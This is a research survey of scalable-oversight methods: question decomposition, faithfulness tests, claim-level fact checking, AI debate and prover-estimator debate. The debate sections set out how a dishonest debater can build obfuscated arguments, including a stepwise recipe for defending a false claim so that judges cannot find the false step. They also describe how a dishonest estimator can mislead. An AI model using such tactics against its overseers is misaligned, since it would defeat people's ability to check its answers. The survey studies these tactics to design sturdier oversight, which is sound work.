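Most factual questions have one right answer, so answers to them are much easier to grade than book summaries. Questions that need several facts also suit tests of decomposed oversight, because a judge can often look up each fact separately.

### Questions that need several facts

For Complex Web Questions, a program combined simple questions about a database into harder ones, and people reworded the results. For HotpotQA, people wrote questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them, so the solver has to work out what to look up.

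One of the Complex Web Questions is "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" Leaving out primary schools, it splits like this:

1. Which schools did Rutherford attend? Nelson College, Canterbury College, and Trinity College, Cambridge.
2. When did each open? Nelson in 1856, Canterbury in 1873 and Trinity in 1546.
3. Which date is the latest? 1873, so the answer is Canterbury College.

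A judge can easily look up the three dates. The list of schools is harder to check because it may be incomplete. If an expert leaves out Canterbury College, the other two dates and the comparison between them are still correct, but the answer becomes Nelson College.

In 2019, Ought built a system around GPT-2, an early language model, that split these questions into parts, searched Google for each one and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought also trained GPT-2 to split estimation questions such as the one about the frog, and its steps matched a person's 15% of the time. That figure may understate how often the steps were good, since a different split can work just as well. For example, to estimate the weight of all the world's beards, another of Ought's questions, someone could multiply the number of beards by their average weight or the total volume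 of hair by its density. Ought called the results weak initial evidence that this kind of training was promising.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which a model that had answered every sub-question correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the model write out its reasoning narrowed this gap, and having it ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed it further.

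### Whether the written steps drive the answer

Checking a model's steps tells a judge little about its answer if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting makes reasoning more faithful, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared three methods, which differ in how much the model can see at each step:

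- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes sub-questions and answers them one after another, with the main question in view throughout.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes sub-questions, and a separate call answers each one without seeing the main question. The model can put these answers into further sub-questions. At the end, it reads the main question again together with all the sub-answers.

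One example asks whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With factored decomposition, one model call identifies Scooby Doo as a Great Dane. A separate call receives only the question of how big a Great Dane is, so its answer can't be adjusted to suit a conclusion about kangaroos.

The model came from the same base as Claude 1.3. It answered 300 questions from each of four sets: StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

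Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed the reasoning or the question in three ways:

1. They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer from what was left. If it already gives its final answer after one step, the later steps probably did little.
2. They had the model put a mistake into one step and rewrite everything after it. They then checked whether the final answer changed.
3. They added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this suggestion in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence that the written steps did not show.

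| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The model scored 79.7% when it had seen some worked examples but did not write out any reasoning. Factored decomposition therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from chain of thought, but it did best on all three tests of faithfulness.

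The wrong suggestion hurt chain-of-thought decomposition most, even though that method also uses sub-questions. This suggests that the protection came from hiding the main question, and the user's suggestion with it, from the calls that answered the sub-questions. The protection was incomplete, perhaps because the model still saw the suggestion when it wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers.

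The test with planted mistakes is hard to interpret. A model may keep its answer because it ignores its own steps or because the mistake doesn't affect the answer. For example, a planted mistake that gives a Great Dane's weight as 60 pounds needn't change the answer, because a dog of that weight wouldn't fit in the pouch either. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also point out that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to compare it with the written steps, and that they tested only one model.

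Hiding the main question also caused problems. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, got no useful answer, and asked it again. In other cases, the sub-answers supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining why.

### Questions about research papers

Reppert and colleagues, who worked at Ought, split questions about scientific papers for Elicit, its research assistant. Most of the papers reported randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The researchers improved each split in a cycle:

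1. Start with a simple version, in which one model picks the most relevant paragraph and another answers from it.
2. Run it on papers for which people have already written correct answers, known as gold answers.
3. Look through the record of model calls to find the step that caused each wrong answer.
4. Improve that step, often by splitting it further, and run the test again.

They then measured accuracy on papers they had set aside.

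| Question | First version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 55% | 86% |
| How many participants kept to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Most of the failures came from missing the relevant passage. The first version wrongly answered that 14 trials had no placebo, and each time it had missed the passage that described the placebo most clearly. The improved version asked the question of every paragraph and combined the answers. It also listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any of them received a placebo, as the researchers themselves would have done, but this second branch contributed almost nothing.

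Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. A few keyword rules, such as searching for "placebo", scored 94% on whether a trial used a placebo, getting only two fewer trials right than the best version. The rules scored only 10% on what the placebo was, so that question is a better test, but it had just 20 test papers. The papers gave no information on treatment adherence for 79 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, higher than the first version.

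Reppert and colleagues always had the gold answers while they improved the decompositions, so their results show that visible steps help a developer find and fix a fault, but not that a judge without the answers would notice one.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Fact checking starts from a finished text, so it is closer to what an overseer does. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into claims that each contain one piece of information. A sentence saying that Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon, contains at least three.
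2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Mary I of England".
3. Find evidence about each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the judgments into a verdict or score for the whole text.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) combines judgments of individual claims in the simplest way, by taking the share that Wikipedia supports. Models wrote biographies of 183 people. A model split each biography into claims, annotators corrected the split, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. A biography typically had 26 to 41 claims and cost about $4 to annotate.

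ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Scoring whole sentences would have been difficult because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

Min and colleagues also automated the scoring. The best automatic version for each model came within two percentage points of the human score, but this was partly because errors cancelled out. ChatGPT was better than a smaller checker at judging individual claims, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its overall score could be further off than the smaller checker's. An overseer looking for a particular lie should care more about the individual judgments than the overall score.

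The score also depends heavily on which model does the checking. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) used freely available models to rescore existing biographies written by ten models. It ranked the ten in the same order as Min and colleagues' ChatGPT-based version, but GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%. The score is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a text is true.

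SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on many more topics. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that SAFE's score, F1@K, also takes length into account. K is the number of supported facts that readers would want. If K is 100 and an answer has 50 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, its precision is 50/60 ≈ 0.83 and its recall is 50/100 = 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.83 × 0.5 / (0.83 + 0.5) ≈ 0.63.

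*FactAlign* (2024) repeated SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims but 0.82 for unsupported claims, the ones a fact checker most needs to catch. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), later systems such as FASTFACT (2025) and AFEV (2026) still split a text and then check the pieces.

To estimate whether a summary contains any unsupported claim, *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) multiplies the probabilities that each claim is right, which assumes that errors are independent. A summary with ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right.

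In HaluEval, one of two summaries of a document contains a subtle error. ChatGPT was right 61.2% of the time when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary, and 71.2% when separate calls checked each claim. Listing and checking the claims in a single call gave only 63.3%, so most of the gain came from separating the calls. GPT-4 improved only from 75.5% to 76.2%.

George and Stuhlmüller then checked summaries that models had written from eight scientific abstracts. They read about a hundred of GPT-4's judgments and agreed every time it called a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it called one unsupported. Many of the real errors were subtle, such as slightly exaggerating a finding or implying that two separate findings were connected.

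GPT-4's summaries contained an estimated 0.84 errors each, after adjusting for false alarms. When GPT-4 revised them using criticisms of individual claims, the estimate fell to 0.46. Simply asking it to find and correct its own mistakes raised the number of detected errors. But the same checking method both guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so some of the drop may reflect errors the method missed rather than errors GPT-4 fixed.

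### When splitting helps a fact checker

A fact check split into pieces can fail when a piece is paired with the wrong evidence. In the *LongNovel* test, for example, a true claim could look false if its piece of the summary is checked against the wrong part of the novel.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether splitting claims into smaller ones helps models verify them. They split 399 claims that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators picked out the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. Splitting helped significantly when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. It did not help, and often hurt, when the model got the same full set of evidence after every smaller claim.

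In the successful version, people had already done much of the fact checking by finding the right sentences. In the main comparison, the model also received the correct verdict on each small claim, so that result is an upper bound. When a model supplied the verdicts instead, leaving a doubtful claim undecided was safer than guessing.

How finely to split a claim is also unclear. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. This obviously contains two claims, one about each state, but it could be split further, down to "California exists". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that splitting short claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how lowered accuracy, while splitting that adapted to the claim kept accuracy much closer to that of direct checking.

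Splitting claims too little causes the opposite problem. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes claims with several parts that passed verification because the evidence supported one part.

### True claims that mislead

A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. Telling these events in a different order can make it look as though Amy's evening with John provoked the violence. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) use an example like this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* to show what claim-by-claim checking misses.

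MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent but misleading summary in the shuffled order. The score is the chance that a checker rates an accurate summary above a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%.

FActScore's method scored 50.5% with GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, the best result among the existing checkers. Splitting the text removed the information about order that the checker needed. Larger models have come out since, but they can't judge the order without that information either.

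A fairly simple remedy for this problem is to add claims about the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan's own checker does this and scored over 8% higher than existing claim-by-claim methods. Ten events need only nine extra checks if each check compares two neighboring events. These checks work like the extra leaves for a trip's total cost.

Other implied meanings are harder to list. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about John and Marilyn's fight and break-up, which fits the facts but misleads if John had already decided to leave. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) makes the same point about splitting a claim, since the pieces can all be true without conveying what the original implied. The problem is smaller for arithmetic. One system that checked financial claims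 against company filings accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

Splitting can also remove the context that gives a claim its meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes the fragments "She held a role in government" and "The role was under John Major". Neither identifies the woman, and the second makes no sense without the first. Rewording the fragments can fix this, but it can also introduce mistakes, such as a wrong name, and it doesn't always make checking more accurate.

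This method has the most difficulty with omissions, because a missing fact never becomes a claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. It gets a high score because the facts it includes are accurate. SAFE would give a short biography a lower score, but it counts facts without weighing their importance, so the writer could reach the expected number with trivial ones.

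Someone can also mislead by deliberately leaving out a fact. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will provide them. A checker might find good evidence for the claim and approve it. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that compares an article with related material and writes out the fact that seems to be missing. A debate could also reveal the missing fact, because the opponent has a reason to point it out.

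### Debates about disputed claims

Judges of a debate about a public controversy may already believe one side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, treated this prior belief as the judges' handicap. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, including one about whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

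In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds while the judge asked questions. The copies could cite web pages, including unreliable ones. The debates were compared with assigned consultancy. Judges gave their answer and confidence before and after each session. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
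|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptics | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Judges with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Among mainstream judges, final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this gap as a benefit of debate, but about half of it comes from consultancy making these judges worse. The same gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

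The comparison also favors debate because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for how thoughtfully they had taken part. This matters less for the gain within debate, since the same people answered before and after.

Consultancy was most harmful when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started right. In those sessions, about half the judges gave up the correct answer. Consultancy also made judges' confidence less reliable, raising the Brier score from 0.266 to 0.335, where lower is better. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that even after a debate.

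Prior belief was probably not much of a handicap here, because the two groups started with nearly the same accuracy. Someone who trusts masks might wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks, while a sceptic might accept it for bad reasons. The honest debaters may also have had better material, since Rahman and colleagues found reliable sources easily but often had to search specifically for misleading ones.

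Carro and colleagues tied the beliefs more closely to the answers. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Debate raised people's accuracy in this study too. Answers given afterwards with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of all answers. It is less clear whether people corrected the underlying belief. When the final question was about a related claim that the debate had not covered, 58% answered correctly, not significantly better than guessing.

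Models are questionable substitutes for human judges with strong beliefs. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and opinions of their human judges, its accuracy after debates was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without these details. The details raised its agreement with the people it imitated from 52.2% to 64.7% after consultancy, but made no clear difference after debate (67.9% without them and 66.1% with them). Even with the details, about a third of its verdicts differed from the human judges' in both settings. The study also tested climate claims, but only with model judges. Their accuracy fell sharply when consultants argued for the wrong answer and was steadier with debate.

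Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief. It was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4% to 20%. A model that keeps its false belief may just be following its instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how easily a debate can change a person's mind.

Both studies asked judges to separate true claims from false ones. A useful next test would use claims that are true but omit something important, like the census claim. It would compare judges who check each claim against judges who hear from an opponent who knows what is missing.

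## How errors spread or hide in a tree of sub-answers

When judges who use a tree do no better than judges who don't, the final score doesn't show why. The leaf answers may have been wrong, the question may have been split in a way that left something out, or good answers may have been combined badly. A tree can also fail when everyone was careful, because small chances of error add up across many sub-answers.

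### The arithmetic of many sub-answers

Ought's largest album-review tree had 42 sub-questions. Suppose people working on a tree of that size get each sub-answer right 98% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the main answer needs all 42 to be right. The main answer will then be right 0.98^42 ≈ 43% of the time. To raise that to 90%, people would have to get each sub-answer right about 99.75% of the time. In the 2018 puzzles, accuracy fell with depth partly for this reason.

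In many trees, a small error in a sub-answer has little effect on the final answer. If the cell volume is 10% off, the frog's cell count changes by about 10%, which is still accurate enough to tell thirty million from thirty billion. For the same error rate, mistakes also affect fewer trees when they cluster. If one misunderstanding makes six sub-answers wrong in the same tree, more of the other trees have no mistakes than if those errors were scattered.

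The product is useful as a prediction. If 98% of the leaves are right but the main answer is right only 20% of the time, leaf errors probably don't explain all of the failures, and the experimenter should also check the steps that split the question and combine the sub-answers.

In Ought's film experiment, one rejected step was enough to reject a claim. Suppose judges pass each sound step 90% of the time. A true claim with four steps passes 0.9^4 ≈ 66% of the time. A false claim with one bad step passes if judges miss that step and pass the other three. If they miss it 30% of the time, the false claim passes 0.3 × 0.9^3 ≈ 22% of the time.

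| Steps in the argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 22% |
| 10 | 35% | 12% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% |

As arguments get longer, judges reject more true claims and more false ones. In every row, a true claim is three times as likely to pass as a false one, so the last column alone doesn't show that longer arguments make judges better at catching lies.

The 30% figure is also optimistic if a liar chooses where to put the bad step. Ought's film judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence.

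### What voting repairs

The obvious remedy is to have several people judge each step. The table shows how a majority vote changes accuracy on a step that each judge gets right 90% of the time, and on a deceptive step that each judge catches only 40% of the time.

| Judges per step | Ordinary step judged correctly | True four-step claim accepted | Deceptive step caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 40% |
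| 3 | 97% | 89% | 35% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 32% |

Voting removes occasional mistakes, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when a step fools most of the judges. The film claim about "high-school activists" may have been such a step.

Mistakes that all judges share limit how accurate a panel can be, however large it is. Suppose each judge gets 10% of steps wrong, and half of those are steps that every judge gets wrong. Even a very large panel would get 5% of steps wrong, and it would get every step right in a 42-step tree only 12% of the time.

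Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to model judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Under a standard formula, the average of n judges whose errors have a correlation of c is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are still equivalent to fewer than two. An experimenter needs the answer key to measure this error correlation, because good judges also agree when they are all right.

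The voting rule matters too. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses model judges to look for bad responses, and most of their flags were false alarms. The company began to flag a response only if every repeated run of the judge failed it (Russell, 2026, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*). It also loosened the grading instructions and changed its choice of judge models. Together, these changes cut confirmed false alarms by 99% and raised the share of flags that were correct from 0.6% to 49%. The judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures.

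Extreme failures are the easiest for a unanimity rule to catch. If one run catches a subtle failure 90% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. An overseer worried about subtle lies would need to test the rule on a set of them before adopting it.

Judges may also disagree because the question is unclear. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* had five models apply 56 rules, adapted from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. A vote would produce a verdict in those cases, but rewriting the rule is probably better.

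### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

A debate follows only one path through the tree, so the honest debater has to know which branch contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither side knows which branch that is.

In one experiment, people debated physics questions, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were screened for attention and reasoning, and had to get at least one easier physics problem wrong, so that they couldn't work out the debate questions themselves. In each round the debaters gave sub-questions and answers, and one disputed answer became the subject of the next round.

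Simpler tricks had remedies. For example, a debater could say something vague and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes and Christiano's rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had no access to the later part of the debate. People can't be copied, so one solution for human debaters was to let a teammate answer instead, having seen only the earlier part.

Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but there are many steps, only a few are false, and neither debater can identify which.

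Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. The same problem can be shown with a smaller number, 8,051. A quick test proves that 8,051 isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could still argue that it is prime by claiming that no number from 2 to 45 divides it and that no number from 46 to 89 does either. Those ranges are enough because, if 8,051 had factors, one of them would have to be below 90. One of the two claims must be false, but the test doesn't show which. Anyone can find the factor 83 with a little work. With RSA-2048 neither debater can find a factor, so the honest one can say only that the argument contains a mistake, not where it is.

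Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves nothing. But they also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack.

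The dishonest debater can defend each of these claims the same way, which produces four claims, then eight, with exactly one false in each round. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, and its opponent can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere. In two honest arguments about the physics questions, the debaters already had around 30 nodes after writing out less than half of each tree. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater.

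One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported steps. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Another reader suggested debating whether an argument looks obfuscated. Barnes worried that an expert may recognise a suspicious approach from having solved many physics problems, but have no step-by-step reason to give the judge.

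Amplification has an equivalent problem. If a question is split into sub-questions and the model can't answer some of them, the final answer may be wrong, and the overseer can't always tell the resulting tree from a good one without expanding all of it.

It is still unclear how often this happens. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving thought later oversight experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so it is not reassuring that they didn't report it.

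### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely each answer is to be right.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
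4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and so on until a person can judge a claim directly.

In each round, the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims imply a probability for the claim above them. The prover gains points if that implied probability differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs the other way. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the implied probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise each round.

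Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can keep the prover from gaining on average just by giving each subclaim a probability of 75%. If the prover picks one and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false, so its average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Its average gain from saying "too high" is also zero.

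An honest prover has a harder time exposing an error that is spread across several subclaims. For example, a dishonest estimator could say that exactly one of four subclaims is false, when all four are true, and give each a 75% chance of being true. The estimator would then be completely wrong about the main claim but only 25 points off on each subclaim.

The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose eight out of twelve studies favor a drug. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most (8/2) × 5% = 20%, however the errors are correlated, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all twelve studies to be right, ρ would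 be 12 and the limit would be 60%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of splitting:

- If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This holds even if the arguments are unstable, and the estimator needs a limited amount of computation relative to the prover.

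A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can thus expect about a fifth less than one that is always right, so honesty pays. (A 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the definition of stability, so earlier summaries of the theorem may be wrong.)

The guarantee requires small splits, because the limit on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim per split. Fragile arguments also slow training, because the number of debates needed before honesty shows up in the rewards grows like ρ^d. With three levels (d = 3), that is on the order of 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,728 if ρ is 12.

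The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. In the comments, Irving added that the two sides need similar knowledge, and that a much stronger prover could build arguments the estimator can't defend against. Irving also acknowledged that systematic bias in the human verdicts could break the method.

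Barnes's main objection was that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The difficulty in those examples was telling a true but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol is safe because it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

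### The first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on QuALITY questions. Larger models judged the leaves by majority vote. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were close to 50% even though it had access to the story.

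Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence for this is weak because they updated the prover only once every five training rounds, so it had at most 20 updates in 100 rounds and barely changed. They also kept the trees shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that small models struggle to split questions and estimate probabilities, but not whether the protocol would work with models that can do both.

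### One rule or fifty-seven

A judge's standards can change with the number of things it checks at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues gave model judges rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. In one case, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together, including that one.

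The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and the judges were almost always more lenient when given the longer list. Training the judge and making the rules clearer helped, but prompting for structured reasoning didn't reliably help.

This complicates any comparison between split and whole judgments. If the split version catches more violations, splitting may have made the judge better at detecting them, or it may have made the judge stricter. Separate checks also add false alarms, as they did with the *LongNovel* summaries. If the check for each rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 57 independent checks would together flag about 44% of them.

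Liao and colleagues' result is about consistency, which alone doesn't show which verdict is right. The single-rule verdict looks better in the melatonin case, but one rule can qualify another, and a judge who sees only one rule can't account for exceptions in the others. Deciding which verdict is right requires an answer key. Akinwande and colleagues had expert grades for their replication attempts, so they could show that dividing the checklist made judgments more accurate, not just harsher.

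A fair comparison would report missed violations and false alarms separately, or adjust both versions until they raise the same number of false alarms. A third version, in which the judge sees all the rules but gives a verdict on only one, would help identify the cause of the leniency. If this judge is as strict as one who sees a single rule, the leniency comes from having to give many verdicts at once. If it is as lenient as the judge of the whole list, the extra text is enough to cause the leniency.

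### Finding the part that failed

An experimenter can locate the fault in a tree by replacing one part at a time with work known to be good. Fifty questions may be enough to find a large fault, and the replacements build on each other:

1. **Replace the leaves.** Keep the tree, but have a specialist with full access to the evidence answer every leaf.
2. **Replace the splitting.** Have a specialist write a new tree, and give its leaves correct answers too.
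3. **Replace the combining.** Have a specialist who sees only the sub-answers work out the main answer.

The table gives an invented example.

| Version | Accuracy | Likely fault behind the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 58% | |
| Correct leaves | 64% | Judges lacked skill, time or context at the leaves |
| Correct leaves and a specialist's split | 86% | The original tree asked the wrong questions or left some out |
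| Specialist combining as well | 96% | Judges drew the wrong conclusion from good sub-answers |

Most of the loss here comes from splitting the questions, so better judges or more votes would do little to reduce it. The last 4% probably comes from ambiguous questions, errors in the answer key or gaps in the specialist's own trees.

The order affects the result, because correct answers at the leaves can't fix a tree built from the wrong questions. The experimenter should therefore also try the specialist's split with the original judges. In a test of judging, all of this is worth doing separately for true and false claims, because a change that leads judges to accept more true claims may also lead them to accept more false ones.

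Two of Ought's film claims show how the test separates wrong leaf answers from faulty inferences. Quotes misled the judges on the claim about high-school activists, so a correct leaf answer would have fixed it. In the claim about a film's political statement, the subclaims together didn't support the conclusion, so a correct leaf answer would not have helped.

Obfuscated arguments need another check. Replacing their leaves with correct ones would repair the argument, so the problem would look like ordinary carelessness. Before revealing the correct leaves, the experimenter can tell experts that the main answer is wrong and ask which branch contains the mistake. If the experts do no better than chance, a debate over that tree would probably fail too.

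Guan and Hou recommend checking three things in order before any training: whether the leaf judge is reliable on claims with definite answers, whether an untrained model's subclaims fit the claims above them, and whether the estimator's probabilities are accurate on new subclaims. Their training run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days, and checking a few dozen sample trees first could have revealed the incoherent splits.

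## Whether the benefit lasts as the expert gets stronger

A protocol can work well today and fail next year because the expert has improved and the judge hasn't. When people claim that a form of oversight "scales", they mean it would still work in that situation.

### The curve an experimenter has to draw

The direct test is to keep the same judge and the same questions, bring in stronger and stronger experts, and plot how much the protocol adds each time. That means subtracting the floor from the judge's accuracy, and the floor has to be the better of the judge alone and the expert alone. These invented numbers show why:

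| Percent correct | Weak expert | Better expert | Strong expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Expert alone | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Judge with the protocol | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Benefit of the protocol | +10 | +5 | −1 |

As the expert gets stronger, the judge is right more often, but mostly because the expert is. A plot of only the third row would therefore make oversight appear to improve. By the last column, the judge would do better to accept whatever the expert says.

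An experiment with one pair of models fills only one column of this table, so it can't show whether a protocol's benefit is growing or about to vanish. Experiments with few questions can't reliably show how the benefit changes across columns either. With 100 questions per column, each accuracy near 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too wide to tell a benefit of 10 points from a benefit of 5.

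Experimenters often widen the gap by weakening the judge instead of strengthening the expert. This is easier, since small models are cheap and very strong experts are scarce. But a very weak judge may fail because it can't follow any argument, and we learn little from that about how a competent judge would handle an expert who is too strong. A third approach is to keep both fixed and deepen the tree one level at a time. If the benefit stops growing after two levels, adding more won't help the judge keep up with stronger experts.

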